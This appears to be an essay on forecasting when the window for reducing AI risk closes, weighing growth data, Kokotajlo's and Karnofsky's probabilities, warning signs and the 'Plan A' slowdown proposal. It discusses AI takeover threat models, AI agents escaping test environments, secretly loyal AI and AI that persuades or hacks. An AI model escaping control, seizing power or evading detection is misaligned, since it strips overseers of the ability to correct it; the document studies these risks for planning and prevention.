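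The older growth figures are uncertain. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that a model treating modern growth as part of a very long acceleration probably overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times. It argues that the industrial revolution could plausibly have been a "phase transition" instead, a change from one kind of economy to another. In that case, an observer in 1700 could not have predicted the boom by extending the earlier trend. The essay also argues that there is less reason to expect another explosion in growth than others think. If there isn't one, the window could close without a boom before or after it.

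### What growth figures can show in 2026

AI systems in 2026 can hack in coordinated groups and persuade strangers better than skilled people can, but world output is growing far more slowly than 9 per cent a year. This is what we would expect from Kokotajlo's argument, because a developer can demonstrate a new ability as soon as a model has it, while businesses need time to change how they work.

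AI companies' revenue can rise very fast without making much difference to world growth. The world economy is slightly over $100 trillion, so if AI revenue increased by $100 billion in a year and all of that were new output, it would add about 0.1 percentage points to growth. It would add less if customers paid for AI by spending less on other software. Davidson's threshold for a significant economic effect is about $5 trillion a year, fifty times as much. Revenue responds to new capabilities sooner than GDP does, and Kokotajlo thought the stock-market value of leading AI companies was a significantly better guide than gross world product. But a high valuation mostly reflects what investors expect to earn, and they could be right about profits even if nobody knows whether the systems are safe.

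Adoption figures can also mislead, because a firm may count as using AI after a few employees have tried a chatbot. If 20 per cent of firms use AI for 5 per cent of their work and save a quarter of the time on it, total working time falls by only 0.25 per cent (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.25). Spread over five years, that is 0.05 per cent a year, too little to see in national productivity statistics. If every firm used AI for half its work and saved the same share of time, total working time would fall by 12.5 per cent. The share of work that AI does would therefore be more useful to know than the share of firms that use it.

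GDP can also miss some of what AI produces. Statisticians calculate growth roughly by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending. If AI services grow by 50 per cent in a year but account for 1 per cent of spending, they add half a percentage point to GDP growth. If their price then falls sharply, people may use far more of them while spending less, so their weight falls. AI systems that mostly worked for one another could become much more capable while the goods and services that people bought hardly changed.

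Flat growth may instead mean that AI is less capable than demonstrations suggest, or that physical work limits what it can add. In Davidson's model, even unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP only about fourfold until the economy had more equipment or better technology. Such limits would delay an economic boom, but an AI that only needed to persuade a committee could act before they were overcome.

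People who expect different things from AI can also draw opposite conclusions from the same figures. Kokotajlo later pointed out that if human-level AI arrives in 2030 and Christiano is right about a slow takeoff, world output should double between 2025 and 2028. If output grows by about 3 per cent in both 2025 and 2026, it would then have to grow by about 37 per cent a year for two years. This is very hard to believe, so either human-level AI will take longer or growth won't give several years' warning. Kokotajlo said he mostly responded by doubting a slow takeoff, while Cotra and Christiano mostly doubted that human-level AI would come so soon.

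The figures are therefore weak evidence about which event will come first. Suppose a forecaster thinks the window is equally likely to close before or after the boom. Suppose also that the chance of seeing strong AI and normal growth in 2026 is 80 per cent if the window will close first and 70 per cent if the boom will come first. Seeing both would then raise the forecaster's probability that the window closes first from 50 to only 53 per cent.

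Growth statistics could at best help measure the lag between useful AI and an economic boom. To estimate the lag between dangerous AI and the loss of human influence, forecasters need to know how long people will still be able to find faults in AI systems and act on them. If developers began to find faults too late to stop a system, the window could be closing even while growth stayed at 3 per cent.

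## Estimating when the window will close

The fullest published attempt to put probabilities on the AI point of no return is in comments Kokotajlo wrote to Karnofsky in 2021 and 2022. Karnofsky had argued that transformative AI had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. Kokotajlo replied that he would be "mildly surprised" if the point of no return had not come by then. He thought transformative AI would follow within five years, and possibly within five seconds.

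Both started from Bio Anchors, Cotra's forecast of when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. The forecast depends heavily on the training horizon, which is how long a system has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one learning to run a company might not get any for months. If feedback comes every 100,000 steps instead of every step, the same amount of feedback takes about 100,000 times as much computing power. If every dangerous task has a long horizon, developers may not be able to afford the training by 2036.

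Karnofsky thought that any case for transformative AI by 2036 needed several uncertain things to go right. Kokotajlo countered that the window would stay open until 2036 only if every task that could close it had a long horizon and developers failed to find a more efficient way to train for any of them. Karnofsky answered that people could also have listed many imaginable routes to advanced AI in 1970 or 1990, and would have been wrong to expect it within fifteen years. He was right that a long list of routes proves little without an estimate of how likely each one is, and he suggested that Kokotajlo provide those estimates.

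### Six paths and their probabilities

Kokotajlo imagined that it was 2030 and that algorithms, hardware and spending had advanced as Cotra projected. He also assumed that the scaling laws had held, meaning that models had kept improving predictably as developers made them larger and trained them on more data. He then estimated the chance that each of six paths would lead to the point of no return.

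| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| A task that could close the window has a short horizon | 65% |
| A fairly small model learns such a task with a medium horizon | 20% |
| A large model trained on short tasks generalises to a dangerous one | 60% |
| Several AI systems divide a dangerous task between them | 25% |
| New algorithms make long-horizon training far cheaper | 33% |
| Developers scale up EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from two hours of play | 20% |

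The tasks he had in mind were persuasion, speeding up AI research, and whatever an AI that plans and understands its strategic situation would do to gain power, and he added a category for unknown tasks. Faster AI research would not close the window by itself, but he included it because he expected it to lead quickly to something that would. In the first row, he gave persuasion a 50 per cent chance of having a short horizon, AI research 25 per cent and unknown tasks 15 per cent.

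Kokotajlo described the numbers as off the cuff and said they felt as if they added up to about 80 per cent. The chance that at least one of the six paths would work is about 95 per cent if they are independent, and 65 per cent, the figure for the most likely path, if they overlap as much as possible. His 80 per cent therefore implies a good deal of overlap, though he didn't say how much.

Some of the entries are easy to question. Kokotajlo based the 33 per cent on two major changes of method in sixty years of AI research, but at that rate the chance of another between early 2022 and the end of 2030 is about a quarter. He also had to assume that the change would close the window soon afterwards. For EfficientZero, he calculated that a $10 billion computer running for 100 days could give the system 22 years of experience and a model a thousand times as large. Karnofsky objected that EfficientZero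 needs little experience only because it simulates a great deal more, which uses a lot of computing power. Kokotajlo conceded that he needed to think about this.

Karnofsky thought the probabilities were too high and pointed out that the paths were not independent. He also asked how much lower the probabilities would be for five years instead of fifteen. Kokotajlo replied that he put the chance of crossing the point of no return within five years at "something like 20%".

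### What can be scored

That forecast probably dates from 18 January 2022. Two comments from this exchange, dated 19 November 2021 and 18 January 2022, appear in the list of later posts and comments that link to Kokotajlo's October 2020 post. The later date is more likely because the forecast came late in the discussion. The five years would then end in about January 2027. If the risk is constant, a 20 per cent chance over five years is about 4.4 per cent a year (0.956⁵ ≈ 0.80).

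Nobody can score the forecast properly, because Kokotajlo never specified what would count as crossing the point of no return. He didn't name the group, the size of the loss or a judge. In a later reply he said that he had no good metrics and was working on them. Even with good metrics, a judge in January 2027 could not be sure whether the point had passed, since a developer might already have accepted a flawed safety method without anyone knowing.

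The window still appears to be open, though this judgement is provisional. In 2026 outsiders investigated a serious failure at OpenAI, and the company twice stopped training its most advanced models. People working on AI risk also have a much larger audience than in January 2022, the forecast's baseline for any loss. But one period in which the window did not close is weak evidence about whether Kokotajlo's 20 per cent was reasonable. A forecaster who had said 2 per cent would have given this outcome a 98 per cent chance, compared with Kokotajlo's 80. Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour the more sceptical one by only 55 to 45.

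Kokotajlo also tied his forecast to something easier to check, his August 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes AI progress year by year. He told Karnofsky that if the world in five years resembled the end of the story, he would be more confident that the point of no return would come between 2026 and 2036, even though the first five years would have passed without it.

Suppose, for illustration, that he gave the point of no return a 20 per cent chance of coming in the first five years, up to 2026, 55 per cent in the following ten, and 25 per cent later or never. If it hasn't come by 2026, the last two figures rise to 69 and 31 per cent, so the chance of it coming by 2036 has dropped from 75 to 69 per cent. Now suppose that the AI progress seen by 2026 was twice as likely if the point of no return will come by 2036 as if it won't. Taking that progress into account raises the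 chance to 81 per cent, higher than the original 75.

The story did resemble 2026 in several respects. Collier (2026) reviewed it with Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had correctly predicted that developers would move from chatbots to systems that reason in writing, then to groups of agents that check one another's work, and that AI assistants would arrive in 2026. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly, but he told Collier that the real figure was already in the billions. He had overestimated how quickly companies would build new chip factories.

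His largest miss matters more for the AI-PONR. In the story, AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet by 2026, so that liberals and conservatives use separate technology. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically got this wrong, although he remained very uncertain how much AI influences opinion, because the people who run bot networks don't publish their results. He had also thought persuasion was the task most likely to have a short horizon. In his 2021 list, he treated AI's ability to persuade and its effect on politics as almost the same thing. He seems to have been right about the ability, given how well AI now persuades strangers, but wrong about how soon it would change politics.

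### Combining the triggers

A forecaster can also start from the triggers and estimate how likely each is to close the window in a given year. The annual risks in this table are invented.

| Trigger | Risk per year | Risk over 5 years | Risk over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 3% | 14.1% | 26.3% |
| Persuasion tools | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Cheap weapons | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Dependence on AI | 2% | 9.6% | 18.3% |
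| Any of them, if independent | 6.8% | 30% | 51% |

To get the last row, multiply the chances that each trigger does *not* close the window:

0.97 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.932

The window's chance of staying open for five years is then 0.932⁵, or about 70 per cent.

The triggers are unlikely to be independent, because faster AI progress would make all four more likely. If they overlap as much as possible, the other three close the window only in futures where a takeover would have closed it anyway, and the five-year risk is 14 per cent, less than half the independent figure. If no two could happen in the same future, the risk would be 34 per cent, the sum of the four.

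Overlap also affects how much preventing a single trigger helps. With independent triggers, eliminating the risk from persuasion tools would cut the five-year total from 30 to 26 per cent. With complete overlap, the total would stay at 14 per cent. Even eliminating the takeover risk would lower it only to 9.6 per cent, because dependence would still close the window in most of the same futures.

Forecasters can easily count the same future under two triggers. For example, a government might rely on an AI system so heavily that it ignores evidence of misalignment, and the system might later take control. If one forecaster included this under dependence and another under takeover, adding their figures would count it twice. Kokotajlo's list has a similar problem, since it includes faster AI research as a separate task, but faster research closes the window only by producing something else on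 the list. Assigning each future to whichever trigger closes the window first avoids the double counting.

### Why the risk is unlikely to be constant

A constant annual risk makes the arithmetic easy, but it is a poor assumption while AI capabilities are accelerating, and it doesn't fit Kokotajlo's own statements. At 4.4 per cent a year, the chance of reaching the point of no return within fifteen years is 49 per cent, which is too low for him to be even "mildly surprised" if it hadn't come by 2036. If that phrase means he put the chance at 75 per cent, the annual risk has to average about 11 per cent over the last ten of those years.

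A rising risk also makes past safety less reassuring. Suppose the total risk over five years is still 20 per cent, but the yearly risk roughly doubles each year. It then starts at 0.7 per cent and reaches 11 per cent in the fifth year. In the sixth year it is about 21 per cent, about the same as the total for the first five years. A forecaster who had seen the same five uneventful years but assumed a constant risk would expect only 4.4 per cent for the sixth.

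The risk could fall instead. Better monitoring might reduce the risk of a takeover, and checks on DNA orders might reduce the risk from weapons. If AI progress stalled, the risk might drop for years. A forecaster should therefore plot a separate risk curve for each trigger and say what would change it. For example, the annual risk of a takeover might rise with each new generation of AI agents, while the annual risk from weapons might fall once a new defence is in place.

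### Forecasts that can supply part of the answer

Forecasts of AI capabilities can help with these curves. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI system that could replace a leading AI company's human programmers. This forecast is useful for the takeover trigger because such a system could speed up AI research and leave less time to check each new model. But the window might close before then, if governments have become too dependent on weaker systems, or years later, if companies keep the automated coder under control. Estimating when the window will close therefore also requires estimating the time between the automated coder's arrival and the loss of influence.

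METR measures the length of tasks AI can do by how long they would take a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a person an hour. This is different from the training horizon in Bio Anchors. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, or ten months at the faster rate and 22 at the slower one.

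METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend is hardest to measure at the long time horizons that matter most. The tasks are also mostly in software, and a 50% success rate may be too low for an AI that would be caught if it failed. Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to reach to close the window. Persuading a committee to accept a bad safety method might take a few hours of work, while running a secret operation for a year would take far more.

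Estimates from expert surveys change more slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as its expert panel's median year for AGI, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that wrote excellent software but was a poor accountant would not qualify, though it might be able to escape from its developer. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

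Bio Anchors' record is a reason to treat all such dates with caution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that the median date for AGI moved from 2053 to 2043 when Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. According to the essay, even 2043 now looks rather late, although that effect has barely begun. The essay draws on John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared Davidson's model with AI's actual progress since 2020. A careful model only a few years old could therefore be wrong by a decade or more about capabilities, which are much easier to measure than influence.

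### Mistakes that move the date

The most common mistake is to use the AGI date as the deadline. The window could close earlier, but there is no fixed number of years to subtract. Kokotajlo puts the point of no return between five seconds and five years before transformative AI, so if transformative AI arrives in 2035, the window might close in 2030 or on the same day. Christiano thinks that if people could create unprecedented political will, the economy would probably accelerate before the window closes. That would put the close later still.

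A median can mislead when much of the risk comes early. Suppose a forecaster gives the window a 20 per cent chance of closing by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2042. The median is sixteen years away, but there is a one in five chance that work finishing in 2030 will be too late. Two forecasters can also share a median of 2042 while one gives a 2 per cent chance by 2030 and the other gives 30 per cent. The title of one post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends using the year with a 10 per cent chance, instead of the year with a 50 per cent chance, as both the headline and the deadline. This is sensible, but a single early date can hide later risk, so a forecast should give the probability that the window will have closed by each of several years.

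A group's influence over the outcome can grow as the outlook worsens, so people may also be wrong to decide that the point has passed because things look bad. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 60 per cent if a group does nothing and 80 per cent if it does its best, so its influence is 20 percentage points. If bad news about alignment lowers these figures to 30 and 60 per cent, the group has more reason to be frightened, but its influence has risen to 30 points.

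A better forecast would include a rule for settling it. For example, forecasters could predict whether, on 1 January 2030, at least six of nine named judges will agree that AI safety researchers outside the AI companies have lost at least half the influence they had in January 2027, mainly because of AI. Forecasters who disagreed would then at least be predicting the same event. The judges could still be wrong, and they could not yet know whether the loss would last, but they could vote again a few years later.

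### Signs that the window is closing

Karnofsky and Kokotajlo each listed observations that would change their forecasts. Karnofsky said he would expect transformative AI within fifteen years or less if, for example, AI assistants could do multi-step tasks about as reliably as a human assistant and seemed to be improving towards doing the work of top scientists. He would also take notice if developers began training runs that could in theory produce AGI. Kokotajlo listed developments that would lengthen his forecast to 20 or 30 years, including a collapse in AI investment or an obstacle that leading companies couldn't overcome after years of work.

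These lists help forecast AI progress, but almost every item on them concerns capabilities. To see whether the window is closing, forecasters also need to watch what people can still do to reduce the risk. Below is one suggested sign for each trigger.

| Trigger | Sign that the window is narrowing | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Developers take longer to discover misbehaviour than the AI needs to do serious harm | Better monitoring can reveal old failures and make the record look worse |
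| Persuasion tools | Officials keep repeating claims about AI safety long after good evidence has refuted them | They may have ordinary political reasons |
| Cheap weapons | Untrained people using AI complete whole laboratory projects that others can't | They may still be unable to get dangerous materials |
| Dependence on AI | Public services fail drills in which they have to work for a week without AI | A badly planned drill can fail for other reasons |

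The first sign is how long developers take to discover misbehaviour compared with how long the AI would need to do serious harm. The window narrows when discovery slows or the AI becomes able to do harm faster. If discovery takes five days and the harm would take thirty, developers have 25 days to respond. If discovery slows to ten days and the AI becomes able to do the harm in eight, they will be too late even if they respond at once. A rise in reported incidents would not show this, because it could mean either that AI is behaving worse or that people are getting better at catching it.

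Somebody also has to collect such signs and act on them. *Early-warning Forecasting Center* (Zhang, 2022) proposed a group of skilled forecasters who would watch for emerging crises, particularly in AI and biology. They would concentrate on short-range forecasts, covering about one week to three years. These can be tested much sooner than a forecast for 2050, so the group could learn from its mistakes. The aim was to give people several weeks to redirect their work before a crisis or in its early stages, possibly with a separate team ready to respond.

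Several weeks is long enough to use an existing measure, such as a law that lets a government suspend a training run, but far too short to write that law. An early-warning centre would therefore help most with the takeover and weapons triggers, where events could move suddenly and a prepared response could stop them. It would help less with dependence, which grows over years and needs an early response.

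False alarms would also be frequent. Suppose the window has a 0.5 per cent chance of closing in a given month. The centre would raise an alarm in 80 per cent of the months when this was about to happen, and in 5 per cent of other months. When an alarm came, the chance that it was real would be

(0.005 × 0.8) ÷ (0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.05) = 7.4%

About thirteen alarms in fourteen would be false. The alarms could still be worthwhile if the first response were modest, such as an extra inspection or a week's pause. But if every alarm led to a demand to shut down the industry, governments would soon stop listening.

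Developers or governments could settle their response in advance by agreeing on red lines, which are limits they won't let AI cross. For example, they could ban systems that can copy themselves to outside computers without permission. People can better decide when to stop before they have a valuable new system in front of them. Red lines also give forecasters a clearer event to predict than the point of no return, provided everyone agrees on how to test whether a line has been crossed.

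A red line has to be set well below the dangerous level of capability, because enforcing a limit takes time. Suppose a measurable capability doubles every four months and governments need a year to enforce a limit. The capability will double three times during that year, so governments have to start when it is at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every 89 days, they have to start at about one-seventeenth. At that stage the system may look harmless, and companies will have good reason to say the line is too strict.

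## Choosing plans that pay off in time

A planner with an estimate of when the window will close can use it to compare plans. Let v be a plan's value if it finishes in time, P the chance that the window is still open after the plan's lead time, and k the share of the value that survives if the window closes first. The plan's expected value is then

v × [P + k × (1 − P)]

If the risk of closing is the same every year, P is (1 − r)ᴸ, where r is the yearly risk and L is the lead time in years.

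Take a quick plan worth 1 unit after two years and a slow plan worth 1.5 units after six. If neither has any value once the window has closed (k = 0), their expected values are as follows:

| Risk per year | Quick plan | Slow plan |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| 7% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 9.6% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 11% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The two plans are equally good at about 9.6 per cent a year. Kokotajlo's 2022 forecasts imply roughly 4.4 per cent a year for the first five years and perhaps 11 per cent for the next ten, so someone who accepted them all could still choose either plan, depending on the starting date.

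Uncertainty about the risk favours the slow plan. At a known risk of 11 per cent, the quick plan is worth more. But if the planner thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2 or 20 per cent, which also averages 11, the slow plan is worth 0.86 and the quick one 0.80. This is because, compared with a known risk of 11 per cent, a 2 per cent risk raises the slow plan's value by more than a 20 per cent risk lowers it.

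Ord makes a similar argument in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), where he advises people to plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80 per cent range runs from three to a hundred years away. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact and that there is about a one in five chance transformative AI will arrive first, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. If someone's best option before considering AI takes five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

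Ord's estimate runs to the arrival of transformative AI, but the window for reducing AI risk may close earlier. If it closes two years earlier, the book would keep 73 per cent of its value instead of 80, assuming the constant yearly risk implied by his one-in-five figure. This loss is modest, so a book much better than the author's next-best idea would still be worth writing.

### A degree taken for its credentials

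Kokotajlo's example of a plan that pays off too late was spending several years on relatively unimportant work to gain credentials. He thought most plans to go to graduate school were like this, and his short timelines made him pessimistic about them.

Whether he is right depends on how much the degree improves the work that comes after it. Suppose someone could start working on AI risk now or after a five-year degree. If every year of work is equally valuable until the window closes, and we ignore retirement, the degree is worth the delay only if it multiplies the value of each later year by at least 1 ÷ (1 − r)⁵, where r is the yearly risk that the window closes. That is about 1.4 at a risk of 7 per cent a year, and about 2.3 at 15 per cent.

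Some degrees pass this test easily. A doctorate might let someone do ten times as much good if it qualifies them for a government post that requires one, while a researcher whom an AI safety group would hire today may gain very little. Work done during the degree also counts. If that research is half as valuable as the job would have been, the multiplier needed at 15 per cent falls from 2.3 to 1.6, so Kokotajlo's warning is strongest for degrees taken mainly for the credentials. A student can also leave early if time seems to be running out, but would then forgo the credential.

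### Which scenarios to plan for

A planner can use the yearly risk to estimate how likely a plan is to finish in time, but also has to consider how much good the work would do in different futures. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, separates the probability of each scenario from its leverage, the impact someone could expect to have if it happened. If the window has a 20 per cent chance of closing within five years, work aimed at that case deserves priority only if its leverage is more than four times what it would be if the window closed later.

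One person's work will probably make more difference if the window for reducing AI risk closes early. Few people work on the problem today, and if the window closes soon, nobody else will have time to join them. If it closes late, many more researchers and political leaders will probably take up the problem, so each person's work will matter less. A reader who replied to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum added that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present one. The reader gave about a 25 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. The reader also expected work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI took longer, but was less confident that work aimed at long timelines would help if AI came soon.

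A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* pointed out that other disasters, such as a world war, are also a reason not to wait. These risks accumulate over time, so they reduce the value of plans for 2045 much more than that of plans for 2029.

However, people might neglect a scenario because there is little anyone can do about it. If AI companies will build uncontrollable systems within eighteen months no matter what outsiders do, outsiders have almost no leverage in that scenario.

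Long timelines also give efforts time to grow, as with two projects that would not have looked impressive after three years. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income. According to Forethought, more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

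People with the same forecast can reasonably make different choices. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney argues that staff at leading AI developers and people in key government posts should focus on very short timelines, and school pupils on longer ones. A pupil can do little about a decision that an AI company will make next spring, but could be very useful in twelve years.

Ord told Wiblin in August 2026 that work on short timelines has special advantages because it is more concrete and more neglected. He still wanted the community as a whole to spread its efforts over several possible dates. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for early transformative AI, while the people who already work on the problem may be doing too little for the later cases. The second claim is hard to check because nobody seems to have measured how those people divide their effort between the early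 and later cases.

### When later work is worth more

An hour of work can do far more good in one decade than in another, even if it is not too late to reduce the risk in either. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compares planning for a distant threat to being nearsighted. Someone might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety, then learn that another part of the problem mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 might easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

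Other kinds of work are better done early. A group heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course soon, and people who learn a skill young can use it for longer. Recruitment can compound, because new members recruit others. Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that rapid growth might change the movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Money, political influence and supporters also remain useful if the problem turns out differently than expected, because people can redirect them. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion made the same case for general knowledge about the world.

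A closing window limits how long it makes sense to build up resources. If a resource grows by a fraction g each year and the window has a yearly risk r of closing, waiting another year pays only if

(1 + g) × (1 − r) > 1

If the risk is 10 per cent a year, resources have to grow by more than about 11 per cent a year for waiting to be worthwhile. A movement that grows by 20 per cent a year meets that condition, but savings that earn 3 per cent do not, so a funder with only savings should spend them now. Movements eventually run out of people who are easy to recruit, and when growth slows, their members should do more direct work.

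Ord also gives a reason to start some direct research early, which he calls serial depth. Some projects have stages that must be done in order, as builders finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. If the work has six stages that each take a year, hiring ten times as many researchers in the last year won't help much. He was least certain of this point, and the business examples he knew of needed only a couple of years.

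In 2014 he advised spending about a decade mainly on choosing a direction, training and growth, then moving towards research on specific risks. He based this on surveys whose median dates for roughly human-level AI were 2040 and 2050. That decade is over and many forecasts now give earlier dates, so his reasoning now supports more direct work. The nearsightedness is also less severe, because researchers can study real cases of AI agents breaking out of their test environments.

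### The proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040

Some plans try to keep the window open for longer, which also makes other plans more valuable. If a slowdown reduced the yearly risk from 15 to 7 per cent, the slow plan in the table would gain 0.40 units, so ten groups each working on such a plan would gain about 4 units in total. An eleventh group could follow the quick plan, worth 0.72 units, or campaign for the slowdown. The campaign would be the better choice if it had more than about an 18 per cent chance of success. If a hundred groups were working on slow plans, a 2 per cent chance would be enough. This assumes that the slowdown starts at once, so a real campaign would need somewhat better odds. Another reader of *Broad Timelines* thought that people worried about AI do too much alignment research and too little to lengthen timelines.

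AI Futures Project published the most detailed plan of this kind, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It is a scenario in which the US government follows the group's recommendations, called Plan A, and other governments act in their own interests. In the scenario, AI companies build superintelligence (AI better than the best people at everything) in 2040, rather than in 2030 as they would without the plan.

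*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the main steps:

1. The United States and China agree to control the supply of new AI chips and find the existing ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5 per cent.
2. The chips go to licensed data centres, where inspectors from both countries check how companies use them.
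3. From the early 2030s, companies train better systems under a limit on capabilities that both countries raise together.
4. In the mid-2030s, they pause at roughly the level of the most brilliant people. They keep these systems in secure data centres and use them for alignment research.
5. Around 2040, once people are confident that the systems are aligned, AI takes over a few ultimate powers, such as control of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

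Companies would also have to publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. He told Lawfare in August 2026 that openness would let outside scientists check whether training was safe, help more companies and countries catch up, and make it harder for a developer to give its AI a secret loyalty. The group ranks losing control of AI and the concentration of power as the top two problems, ahead of a third world war, job losses and terrorists with biological weapons.

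The group doesn't want to wait much longer than a decade, because it expects the agreement to break down eventually. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A treaty with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty. China might also use hidden chips to build a dangerous system, and the group calculates that this would take more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would make such a system cheaper to train, until a secret project needed only a few computers.

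Some critics think the plan is still too fast. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects people who use AI to work on alignment to reach wrong answers and carry on anyway. He would prefer a complete shutdown, though he thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to order one. If he is right, the transfer of powers around 2040 could be the point of no return, as reliance on Safer-4 could have been in *AI 2027*.

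Tom Davidson objects that the plan would create "dry tinder". Companies would build many new data centres during the slowdown, and if the agreement then collapsed, a race to superintelligence would go much faster than one today. Kokotajlo guessed that a hundred times as much computing power would make AI research ten times as fast, so a stage that would now take a year might take five weeks. In response, the group proposes making sure that either side could destroy the new data centres if the agreement failed. For this to work, governments would have to carry out the threat during a crisis, when each might hope to keep its own data centres.

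Openness also has risks. In the forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader feared that researchers who published freely would discover a way to train superhuman AI on modest hardware, which inspecting large data centres could not prevent. Kokotajlo answered that banning the exchange of ideas would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, but he was open to stricter rules if there was political support for them.

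The journalist Timothy Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. The scenario's economics are also hard to believe. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work in it by the mid-2030s. Mowshowitz considers the growth projections too optimistic, but thinks the plan could still work without them.

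The most obvious obstacle is a lack of political support. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, says Plan A is unlikely to happen but partial versions would still be useful. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret a scenario in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks serious regulation within the United States would be easier to achieve and would make an international deal more likely.

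The plan would also take time to set up. In the scenario, a president elected in 2028 adopts it in 2029, and the infrastructure is ready in 2030. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he expects superintelligence before 2030 if nobody slows it down. If he is right, a government that kept to this timetable would be too late. Alexander says the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. Engineers could begin that work now, before any government has agreed to use the equipment.

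### Moments when influence may rise

In the scenario, Plan A becomes possible only after several alarming AI incidents convince the US government that it has lost control of events. Guest, in *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, calls such a turning point a risk awareness moment. After it, the relevant people are so worried about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. The relevant people might be the public, a few ministers or the heads of AI companies, depending on the measure.

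A book could bring about such a moment without any accident, or concern could spread gradually from person to person, so the idea is broader than that of a warning shot. Kokotajlo described a possible example to Lawfare. A thousand employees of AI companies signed a petition for governments to be able to slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the petition.

Planners can't count on a risk awareness moment. AI might advance too fast for the public to change its mind, and *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that people could dismiss a serious incident or lose sight of it among conflicting claims. Even worried governments might fail to agree with one another, or decide that the benefits of AI were worth the danger. Guest also warns that there may be little time left after such a moment, because an AI system that can frighten governments into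 action may be only slightly less capable than one that can cause an existential catastrophe.

Preparation is most valuable when that time is short, because governments that have become willing to act may still lack the means. A reply to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* suggests treating these moments as windows of opportunity to prepare for, without hoping for a disaster. The post stresses the slow work of running petitions, organizing volunteers and building relationships with institutions. That work would help bring such a moment about and give officials someone to call when it came.

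### False urgency, fatalism and work that outlasts the window

Belief in an early deadline can make people abandon good slow plans for poor quick ones. At a risk of 15 per cent a year, the quick plan in the table is better than the slow one, but if it were worth only 0.7 units, the slow one would be better, by 0.57 to 0.51. Ord nearly made this mistake with *The Precipice*. He wasn't sure he should write it, because he thought AGI might be too close, but he has since met many people who work on the largest risks because they read it. He later ruled out another book for the same reason, and now thinks he gave the argument too much weight.

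Urgency can also tempt people to risk their credibility. Campaigners who announce that everything will be over by 2027 may get attention for a year and then be ignored in 2028. Ord advises people to be less willing to make claims that would discredit them if AI took longer than expected, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs companies and governments.

The opposite mistake is to give up once the point of no return seems to have passed. With eight billion people alive, if a group can still improve the odds of survival by only 3 percentage points, it would save 240 million lives on average. The group also can't be sure that the point has passed. If it is 70 per cent sure, it should still give its plans 30 per cent of their former value, which may be more than it could achieve in any other way.

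One reader of *AI 2040* thought that if AI companies carry on much as they have, there is a 98 per cent chance that people will go extinct or lose any real control over the future. The reader still wanted people to put most of their effort into preparing for a sudden rise in political will, seeing such a rise as one of the most likely ways to get lucky.

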